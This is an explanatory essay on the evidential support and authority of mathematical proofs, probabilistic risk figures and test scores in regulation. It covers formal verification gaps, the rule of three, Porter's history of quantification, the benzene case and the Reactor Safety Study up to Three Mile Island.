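# How proofs, risk figures and test scores gain authority in technology regulation

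## What proofs, risk figures and test scores can establish

Governments regulate technologies such as nuclear reactors, airliners, medicines and computer systems by deciding whether each is safe enough to use. They usually decide before anyone has much experience of the technology in service, so regulators rely on other evidence in its place, much of it mathematical proofs, risk figures or test scores. A mathematical proof shows that a design has some property. A risk figure is a calculated probability of harm, usually per year, per hour of use or per lifetime. A test score is the result of putting a product, or a sample of it, through a set trial.

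People easily confuse the support for a proof, risk figure or test score with its authority. Support is what the evidence behind it shows, given its assumptions. Authority is the weight it carries in a decision. A committee can ignore a well-supported figure or base a policy on one that is little better than a guess. A proof, figure or score has excess authority when a decision rests on a claim that it does not support. John Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the institutions around reactors and aircraft promote excess authority by encouraging, and often obliging, policymakers to treat expert reliability assessments as "established facts".

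### How to recognise excess authority

The records behind a risk figure are better evidence of whether it was well supported than an accident is. An accident with a stated probability of one in a thousand can happen even if the figure was well supported, and a machine with a badly supported figure may never fail.

Checking a claim starts with the text that decision-makers read. Analysts tend to put their assumptions and error margins in the body of a technical report, and whoever writes the summary or sales brochure then leaves them out. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of its own reactor safety study, partly because the summary played down the uncertainties. No summary can include everything, but an omission matters when the decision depends on the unqualified claim.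 Readers can test for this by restoring the qualification and checking whether the decision still follows. For example, a trial might show that an infusion pump fails in fewer than 0.3% of uses, at 95% confidence. A hospital that can accept a 1% failure rate loses little by ignoring the confidence level, but the trial cannot establish that the pump meets a 0.01% limit.

The most telling sign is that people keep using a proof, figure or score after it has been refuted, because ignorance no longer explains the use. According to Downer, officials remained confident in reactor reliability after several meltdowns that seemed to contradict it. Continued use can still be innocent if people keep a discredited number because they have no better one and say so each time they use it.

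### What a proof leaves open

To prove something about a program or a chip, engineers write a specification, a formal statement of what the system should do, and a model, a formal description of the system itself. The proof then shows, by valid steps of inference, that the model meets the specification under stated assumptions. A proof can cover every input in a range too large to test exhaustively. For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One of its theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

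A theorem applies only to the written specification, which may not match what its writers intended. The lean-zip theorem, on its own, would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proofs for a British microprocessor called VIPER, wrote in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that designers can report their intention in a formal language, "but not with checkable accuracy". Mathematicians have the same problem. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told other Lean users that an AI system had proved one of Paul Erdős's problems, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Naskrecki, in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, identifies the correctness of the formal statement as the one thing a proof assistant cannot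 guarantee.

A second gap lies between the model and the physical object. The philosopher James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) argues that proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. It concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of program performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The premise is right, but engineers don't need a completely reliable guarantee, since every calculation about a physical object, such as the load on a bridge, relies on a model. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) gives the more useful rule that each assumption behind a proof needs attention somehow, "though not necessarily by formal verification". People can test the hardware and attack the software that the proof takes for granted.

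Kiran Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had an AI agent test lean-zip with malformed inputs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code had been proved. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the proved code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on and every Lean proof assumes to be sound. That fault illustrates the gap between what a proof models and the program that actually runs. The agent also found that a 156-byte file whose header gave a false size in the exabytes would crash the archive reader, for which nobody had written a specification. Both faults lay outside the proofs, which were worth a great deal where they applied.

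Finally, the proof itself may contain an error, and a machine checker can miss it if the checker has a bug. In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The release notes of Lean (2026) explain that a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. The developers released a fix three days after the false proof appeared. Lean's developer reports in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that the same proof also passed a week-old copy of an independent checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda.

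This was a deliberate exploit, and people who reviewed the argument could see that it cheated. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers; the other party to the wager disagrees. For machine-checked work, this still looks like the smallest of the three gaps, because independent, up-to-date checkers can keep shrinking it. More checking doesn't narrow the other two, which require someone to read the specification and someone to inspect the machine.

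### What goes into a risk figure

The standard definition of risk comes from two American engineers. To analyse a risk, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, is to answer three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Risk can be written as a table in which each row holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole set of rows, $R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fills in this table for a system such as a reactor. Analysts list accident sequences, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and add them up. Bartel describes the US nuclear regulator as still working from the three questions of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*,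 still cites this 1981 definition of risk.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence", because they thought a single number was too limited. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people and the certainty of killing one both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would regulate them alike. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level, and a family of such curves to show how unsure the analysts were about the first.

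The sum can include only accidents that somebody listed, so an accident nobody thought of counts as zero. Critics had raised this objection to the American reactor study, and Kaplan and Garrick accepted it but not the conclusion that reactors should not go ahead. They argued that the list of accidents for any alternative to a reactor is also incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. The argument has some force, but it works only if the hidden risks on each side are of similar size, which nobody knows. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding a row called "other" for everything the analysts had missed, with a probability estimated from the fact that none of it had happened yet. Years later, Garrick himself ranked incompleteness above every other objection to the method.

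The figure also depends on what "probability" means. Kaplan and Garrick used the word for a degree of belief, and "frequency" for the result of repeated trials. They defined a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person can have that same confidence about a horse race that will happen only once. They added that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical numbers, so a degree of belief need not be arbitrary. However, experts seldom have identical evidence.

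The two kinds of number look the same on the page. "0.001 per year" may be a rate calculated from ten failures in 10,000 machine-years, or it may be a panel of engineers' judgment of how likely a failure is. Readers can check the count of failures, but they have to trust the panel's judgment.

### What a test shows, and how much of it

A test score supports a claim about the world only if the test measures the right thing. Downer discusses this as what philosophers call the problem of relevance. Testers have to judge whether a trial resembles real use in every way that matters, and they have no rigorous method for knowing when they have thought of everything. In one of his examples, the US Army had reliability data for its infantry rifles, but unusual humidity and changing discipline among the troops in Vietnam undermined much of it. The data could be accurate for the earlier conditions and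 still not apply to the new ones.

Suppose the test is relevant. How much does a clean result show? Say a product goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure, and let $p$ be its true failure rate. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

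For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials with no failures is about $3/n$. For 1,000 such trials, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be less than 5%.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited it to Hanley and addressed it to surgeons who reported zero deaths or complications in their own operations. They recommended it for samples above 30. At $n = 10$ the rule gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, works through the same case of 1,000 people and no events, where the rate in wider use could still be as high as 0.3%.

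People tend to infer more from a clean record than it supports. A product that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, and would then fail about 1,000 times in its first million uses. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Even the modest bound depends on assumptions about detection and independence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the monitoring catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. A lack of independence can raise it further. If the 1,000 trials are really ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and all repeats of a scenario give the same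 result, then $n$ is 10 and the bound is 26%.

Some statisticians object to the rule for another reason. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in further calculations, because it is the pessimistic end of a range. The paper recommends that analysts state what they already believe about the rate (the prior, in Bayesian terms), update it on the clean trials and use the whole resulting distribution in later calculations. It cautions that supposedly neutral priors can conflict, and they do here. After 1,000 clean trials, a uniform prior gives an average rate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about half that. The paper's recommendation is good advice for an analyst, but a regulator who has to check an applicant's claim may still prefer the cruder rule, because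 it does not depend on what the applicant believed beforehand.

The same arithmetic applies to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which covers accidents of unlisted kinds. If an industry has operated for 3,000 plant-years without such an accident, the record alone supports an upper bound of about one per thousand plant-years, and any smaller figure has to come from belief.

### The trouble with famous cases

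Cases of misplaced trust mostly become known because something went wrong and investigators opened the files. Few people wrote about the proofs and figures that deserved their authority, because there was no scandal. When a proof or figure did not deserve its authority but the system happened to hold up, nobody went back to look. Notorious cases can therefore show how proofs and figures gain too much authority, but they are close to useless for estimating how often this happens.

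A partial remedy is to study cases where trust was earned alongside the failures. Airliners are the best example. Downer argues that the tests and calculations behind their certification cannot, even in principle, support the failure rates that regulators require, but that years of flying have confirmed those rates for most models. Nuclear reactors go through a similar-looking assessment, but they are too few and too different from one another for their service record to confirm the calculated figures.

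## Why regulators ask for numbers

Regulators in many fields ask for calculated figures, including some, such as reactor accident rates, that operating experience has not confirmed. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the American historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to explicit calculation when outsiders distrust them, especially if those officials lack the standing to settle matters privately. He rejects the usual explanation, that governments copied measurement from physics and chemistry because its success there gave it prestige.

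Numbers offer what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, which means following explicit rules so that personal judgment seems absent. A figure that is objective in this sense need not be accurate, but anyone else who follows the rules should arrive at it too. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, compares the practice to income tax. A government could appoint wise experts to tell each citizen what to pay, and they might do better than the tax code. But citizens would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power, so the government writes rules instead. Accountants then look for loopholes, and the government writes more rules.

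In Porter's account, weaker professions are often the ones that submit to such rules. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that published accounts often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's judgment. They lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything. Victorian actuaries in Britain faced similar pressure after insurance scandals. According to Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), they kept their discretion partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public.

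### The Army engineers lose the benefit of the doubt

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, politicians early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need to standardise its methods. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and seldom checked the arithmetic closely.

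In 1935 Congress was preparing to fund river projects that the Army Corps of Engineers had recommended when members added many that the Corps had never considered. The controversy sank the bill, according to a history of flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then limited federal support to projects whose benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded their estimated costs.

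The Act changed little at first, but the new programmes were far larger than the old ones and attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and railways thought canals were none of the government's business. From about 1940 both challenged the Corps at congressional hearings. The utilities said the Corps overstated the value of its hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies through the day. The railways made it explain how it sampled and forecast freight traffic and what interest rates it assumed. These opponents seldom won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

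Rival agencies caused more serious trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of builder depended on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits. The agencies measured these benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade.

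In 1946 the agencies set up a joint subcommittee to look for common rules. It found that they disagreed about what counted as a benefit, how to measure it and how fully to count costs. To convert uneven future benefits into a yearly average, the Corps generally used an interest rate of 4–5%, the Bureau of Reclamation 2.5% and the Department of Agriculture 2%. A benefit of $1 million due in 20 years is worth about $610,000 today at the Bureau's rate, but about $415,000 at 4.5%, the midpoint of the Corps's range.

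The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950) recommended a single set of principles. One was to maximise net benefit, meaning benefits minus costs, instead of the ratio of benefits to costs. A levee that costs $1 million and brings benefits of $3 million has a better ratio than a dam that costs $6 million and brings $10 million, but the dam's net benefit is twice as large. The agencies agreed only to consider the proposals. According to Angry Bear's *Public Works, Economic Stabilization and Cost-Benefit Sophistry*, the president's Bureau of the Budget issued its own circular at the end of 1952.

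Uniform rules let officials compare one agency's figures with another's, but did not guarantee that the forecasts behind those figures were good. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a veteran of the process doubted that the answers had improved: "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers."

### French engineers keep their discretion

French state engineers in the nineteenth century also came under pressure to turn their judgment into rules, but they successfully resisted. They were at least as mathematical as the Americans. They trained at the École Polytechnique, a state school founded in 1794, and were estimating the money value of unpriced public benefits long before the Corps had to. But they had a standing that the Corps lacked. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* credits the school with giving them a unity and collective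 identity. Porter's explanation, as summarised in Hagendijk's review of *Trust in Numbers*, is that they were a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state.

Distrust helps explain why some engineers have to adopt a fixed method and defend it in public, but it cannot be the reason engineers calculate at all, because French engineers calculated without being forced into rules.

### The benzene decision

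American regulators also have to satisfy judges, who can strike down a rule if the agency has not justified it. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene decision. Benzene, an industrial chemical also present in petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited it in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. Its policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly meet.

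OSHA had not estimated how many workers would develop leukaemia at 10 ppm, or how many fewer would at 1 ppm. It said the data did not allow a dose-response curve, which relates the level of exposure to the number of cases, yet it concluded that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable". Only one study gave any evidence of extra leukaemia at or below 10 ppm. Among 594 Dow Chemical workers, three had died of leukaemia, against 0.2 expected deaths, but the researchers thought the three had probably been exposed to other carcinogens at work. An industry witness did draw a curve, which implied that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that estimate but offered none of its own. It did estimate that the rule would require $266 million of capital spending and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

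Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, the one with the most support among the justices who voted against the rule. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so OSHA had to show that exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant. Stevens added that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm.

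The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Four of the nine dissented from the result. People in the field still remembered the numbers, though not always correctly. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) describes the decision as vaguely placing significant risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million.

OSHA then produced a risk estimate, and its *Benzene* (1987) set the same limit of 1 ppm, with 5 ppm for short exposures. This time the limit stood. According to The Synergist, OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, ten times the risk in Stevens's petrol example. Feasibility still determined the limit, so the estimate made the rule defensible but no stricter. Anyone who read the estimate could also see that the legal limit left a large risk, which the phrase "lowest feasible level"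 would not have shown.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that during the delay, between 1978 and 1987, about 9,600 American workers breathed benzene at 1 to 10 ppm and another 370 breathed higher concentrations. It combined counts of exposed workers with dose-response data from three epidemiological studies. OSHA had said in 1978 that the evidence could not support this kind of calculation.

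The significant-risk test can also block action where data are limited, so a hazard that nobody has measured can be treated like a small one. A US Justice Department brief gives the example of dust in cottonseed-oil mills. Medical experts agreed that it had some of the biological activity of the dust in cotton textile mills, and they unanimously recommended medical surveillance for the workers. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied the test and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce.

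The U.S. Supreme Court had left open whether OSHA must also weigh benefits against costs. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), it upheld a limit on cotton dust without requiring that comparison. Chen notes in *What's in a Number* (2018) that the Court cited the 1936 Flood Control Act as an example of a law in which Congress clearly did want one.

Some lower-court judges have pressed agencies for numbers. In 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for failing to quantify the costs of a rule on mutual fund boards, and in 2011 it struck down another SEC rule for relying on insufficient empirical data. Critics replied that the effects of financial rules are too hard to predict for such figures to mean much. If they are right, judges who insist on figures encourage agencies to produce poorly supported ones. In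 2015 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs before regulating power plants, but did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

### American calculations and European committees

*Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen, compared chemical regulation in the United States and Europe. American agencies quantified the risks, while European regulators relied on committees of experts. Porter's thesis predicts this difference, since American officials had more opponents who could challenge them in public. But the comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in much besides trust, including how easily companies and campaigners can sue regulators.

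Relying on experts can also fail. Ravetz describes British regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic, and blames government complacency for much of the "mad cow" epidemic, in which officials failed even to create a database of affected cattle. If officials had been required to publish figures, they might have noticed sooner that they had none.

### Whether numbers spread because they work

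The main rival to Porter's explanation is that people trust numbers because numbers often turn out to be useful, and this has some merit. The Corps built dams, yet it repeatedly calculated that dams in the Chehalis Basin were not worth building. In 1944 it put the costs of two possible dams at 153% of their annual benefits. After a local petition in 1966 it looked again, but none of the new sites had benefits worth more than 0.4 times the costs, and no dams followed. If the Corps had used cost-benefit analysis only to defend decisions it had already made, it should not have kept getting answers that it had reason to dislike.

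Porter's history suggests that the demand for strict methods comes from distrust as well as from the usefulness of calculation. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to spell out its methods when opponents began attacking its forecasts. Researchers in educational testing, drug trials and even parapsychology, whose claims outsiders had reason to question, adopted formal tests of statistical significance before physicists did, although calculation had a better record in physics. Ravetz adds that the leading high-energy physicists, who work with some of the most precise measurements anywhere, depend heavily on knowing which colleagues to believe.

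The two explanations are compatible. Distrust explains who has to produce numbers by a fixed method, and usefulness helps explain why governments keep the method after the dispute ends. Porter's evidence is mainly historical case studies, which do not show how often unchallenged agencies also adopted strict rules. Separating the two explanations properly would require comparing challenged and unchallenged agencies, and the French engineers are only one example.

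### Rules as a restraint on favouritism

Sometimes the distrust is deserved, as in 1935, when members of Congress loaded the flood bill with unstudied projects. Porter himself defends rules for this reason. In an interview with Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, he considers a welfare system in which a few officials decide who gets help by their own sense of need. They may respond to the suffering of people near them, he says, and the system would be especially bad for people whom others see as different. This could happen without any ill will.

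A rule gives less protection when an interested party chooses what goes into the calculation. A study that the local flood authority in the Chehalis Basin commissioned, and received in 2009, estimated the benefits of dams at two possible sites at 2.02 times their costs. Those benefits included $300 million for removing the need to raise a nearby motorway, although it was unclear that anyone would have raised it otherwise. Without the $300 million, the dams would have failed the cost-benefit test. Cato's analysis concludes that studies commissioned by a project's supporters or opponents tend to favour the side that commissioned them. But a careful reader could find the $300 million in the report and dispute it, which is much harder to do with an engineer's unexplained opinion that a dam is worth building.

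## How a reactor risk estimate was reported without its uncertainty

Few readers can find a doubtful figure in the calculated risk of a nuclear reactor and object to it, as they could with the $300 million in the Chehalis dam study, because analysts build up that risk from a great many estimates about valves, pumps, pipes and people. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full calculation of this kind. The summary, which far more people read than the rest of the report, stated the results more confidently than the calculation justified.

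### How a fault tree works

Reactor core melts are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it from the failures of parts, which happen often enough to count. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, and traces its possible causes backwards. Its branches meet at AND gates, where the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, or at OR gates, where any one of them is enough. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and runs forwards in time, splitting at each safety system according to whether the system works. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces fault trees to Bell Labs, which developed them in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

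Take a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the whole job. Each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. The system fails only if both pumps do, so the two failures meet at an AND gate. If they are independent, the chance of losing the system is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both pumps together. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, and it changes the sum:

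$$(0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-4}$$

The system is about 100 times more likely to fail than first calculated, and nearly all of its risk comes from the shared cause. A third pump would cut the first estimate to $10^{-9}$, but the second would stay at about $10^{-4}$ if the shared cause disabled that pump too. The figure of one tenth is also harder to estimate than the figure of one thousandth, because any plant can count pumps that fail to start, while shared failures are rarer and depend on how each plant does its maintenance.

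### Early attempts to put odds on a meltdown

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the study WASH-740 for Congress, which was considering a law to limit the liability of reactor operators. In its worst case, a reactor lost its coolant, the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, and 3,400 people died. Some of the experts whom Brookhaven consulted refused to say how likely this was, according to Bartel, because giving any number would encourage the belief that somebody could calculate one. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

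One in a million was already a familiar number. In 1950 a committee of AEC safety advisers had written that proof of such odds would dispel its concerns about the weapons reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to calculate the real odds a few years later but gave up, because its staff had trouble imagining every way a reactor could fail and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

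Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update in 1964, hoping for better news. Reactors had grown, so the worst case had grown too, to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC then sought a probability to put this in context, and got two that could not be reconciled:

- One, from the limited operating data, showed only that major accidents should happen at most once per 500 reactor-years. A fleet of 1,000 reactors could then have two a year.
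- The other mixed judgment, failure data and system diagrams, and came out between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year.

Bartel's booklet at one point prints the bottom of that range as "10-6". This must be a misprint for $10^{-16}$, because the booklet compares the expected wait for an accident to 700,000 times the age of the universe.

The estimates differed by a factor of up to 20 trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

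A few years later, engineers argued over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something else went wrong. General Electric put it below one in 400 trillion. A number that small can be reached by multiplying five independent one-in-a-thousand chances. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The AEC's staff thought that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands, and outside experts gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The higher estimates made more allowance for shared causes, such as the common defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

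### The Reactor Safety Study

By the early 1970s the AEC was under pressure to give a better account of reactor accident risks. Senator Mike Gravel had asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740, a federal court had ordered the agency to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews, and opponents were attacking it at public hearings on emergency cooling. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the consequences and the probabilities of major accidents. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would make people forget WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing reactor risks with those that people accept every day, and this became the executive summary.

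In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health consequences had a probability of $10^{-6}$, the number they had long expected. He had done little fault-tree work by then, but the estimate persuaded Ramey to let the full study go ahead.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years, about 60 people and roughly $4 million. The NRC published it because Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and given its regulatory work to the new agency. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

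The fault trees in the 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, some 60 times higher than the earlier figure of one in a million. The team also found that the largest pipe breaks, which regulators had designed against, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. It expected most melts to harm few people, because a melt would harm many only if it released radioactivity, the wind carried it towards people and they failed to leave in time. Allowing for these conditions, the team estimated that a person living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in an accident there. Together the two figures imply that a given neighbour would die in only about one in 300,000 melts, and each step from melt to death had its own uncertainty.

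The executive summary listed the reactor estimate of one in 5 billion in a table, under motor vehicles (one in 4,000) and lightning (one in 2 million), with no range for any of them. The motor vehicle figure came from 55,791 deaths in a single year, while no member of the public had died in the kind of reactor accident studied. Charts plotted the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, and according to the text, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The charts counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers.

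The summary gave some uncertainty in notes under its charts, a factor of five either way for the probabilities of nuclear accidents and a factor of four for their consequences. The public statements left out these ranges. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. Unlike the odds of a reactor accident, the odds of a poker hand can be calculated exactly from the make-up of the deck. In a 1975 press release, the NRC called the final report "an objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk.

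### What the Lewis review found

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted a new summary, but the NRC appointed a panel of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. The panel included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They credited the study with making reactor safety a more rational subject and with exposing a check-valve problem, which engineers had already dealt with, that had been the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor.

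The panel could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bands were too narrow. Any source of doubt that the analysts left out would have widened the range, whichever way it moved the central estimate, and the panel found several. Data on many components were thin, and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. Some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the analysts had carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently. Some errors probably made reactors look more dangerous than they were, because the study gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency and often used cautious regulatory assumptions.

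The operating record was too short to confirm or refute the study's estimate. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound of about one in 100 per reactor per year. The study's figure was 170 times lower, and that difference came entirely from calculation.

Lewis's panel did not object to judgment as such, observing that the final odds at a racetrack, which are pure opinion, closely match the results over many races. But racegoers see how their bets turn out, while reactor analysts had never had a core melt to learn from. Panel member Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

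The study's defenders agreed that its error bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the panel's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bands too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

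If the factor of five on probabilities should have been 13 times larger, or about 65, the summary's main comparison would still have shown reactors to be some 150 times less likely than other hazards to kill many people quickly. The comparison was more vulnerable to accidents that the team had treated as negligible, because the error range for the other accidents did not cover them. The panel was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible. In March 1975, seven months before the study came out, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had burned for seven hours and affected many safety systems at once, through more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

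### The NRC withdraws its support

Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement on 18 January in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall reactor risk as reliable. From then on, staff could send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis review attached.

The commission kept the method and let staff use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, if they took account of the panel's criticisms. Staff could not make the probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. Comparisons of reactors with other hazards had to include a statement of the wide uncertainty.

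These instructions separate two uses of a risk figure. The absolute use is to take the number at face value and conclude, for example, that a melt once in 17,000 years is rare enough. The comparative use is to judge only which of two options is riskier, which is safer because errors common to both options cancel out. If the data make every valve look three times more reliable than it is, two designs that each depend on one valve both look three times too safe, but their ranking is still right.

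The errors don't always cancel in comparisons. Analysts who assumed that pump failures were independent would calculate that a three-pump system is 1,000 times safer than a two-pump system. With the shared cause from the earlier example, the third pump adds almost no safety. Comparisons are reliable only when what the model omits affects both options about equally.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, the pumps that normally fed the secondary cooling system stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from taking over. A relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators therefore misjudged the state of the reactor and turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little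 radiation reached the public.

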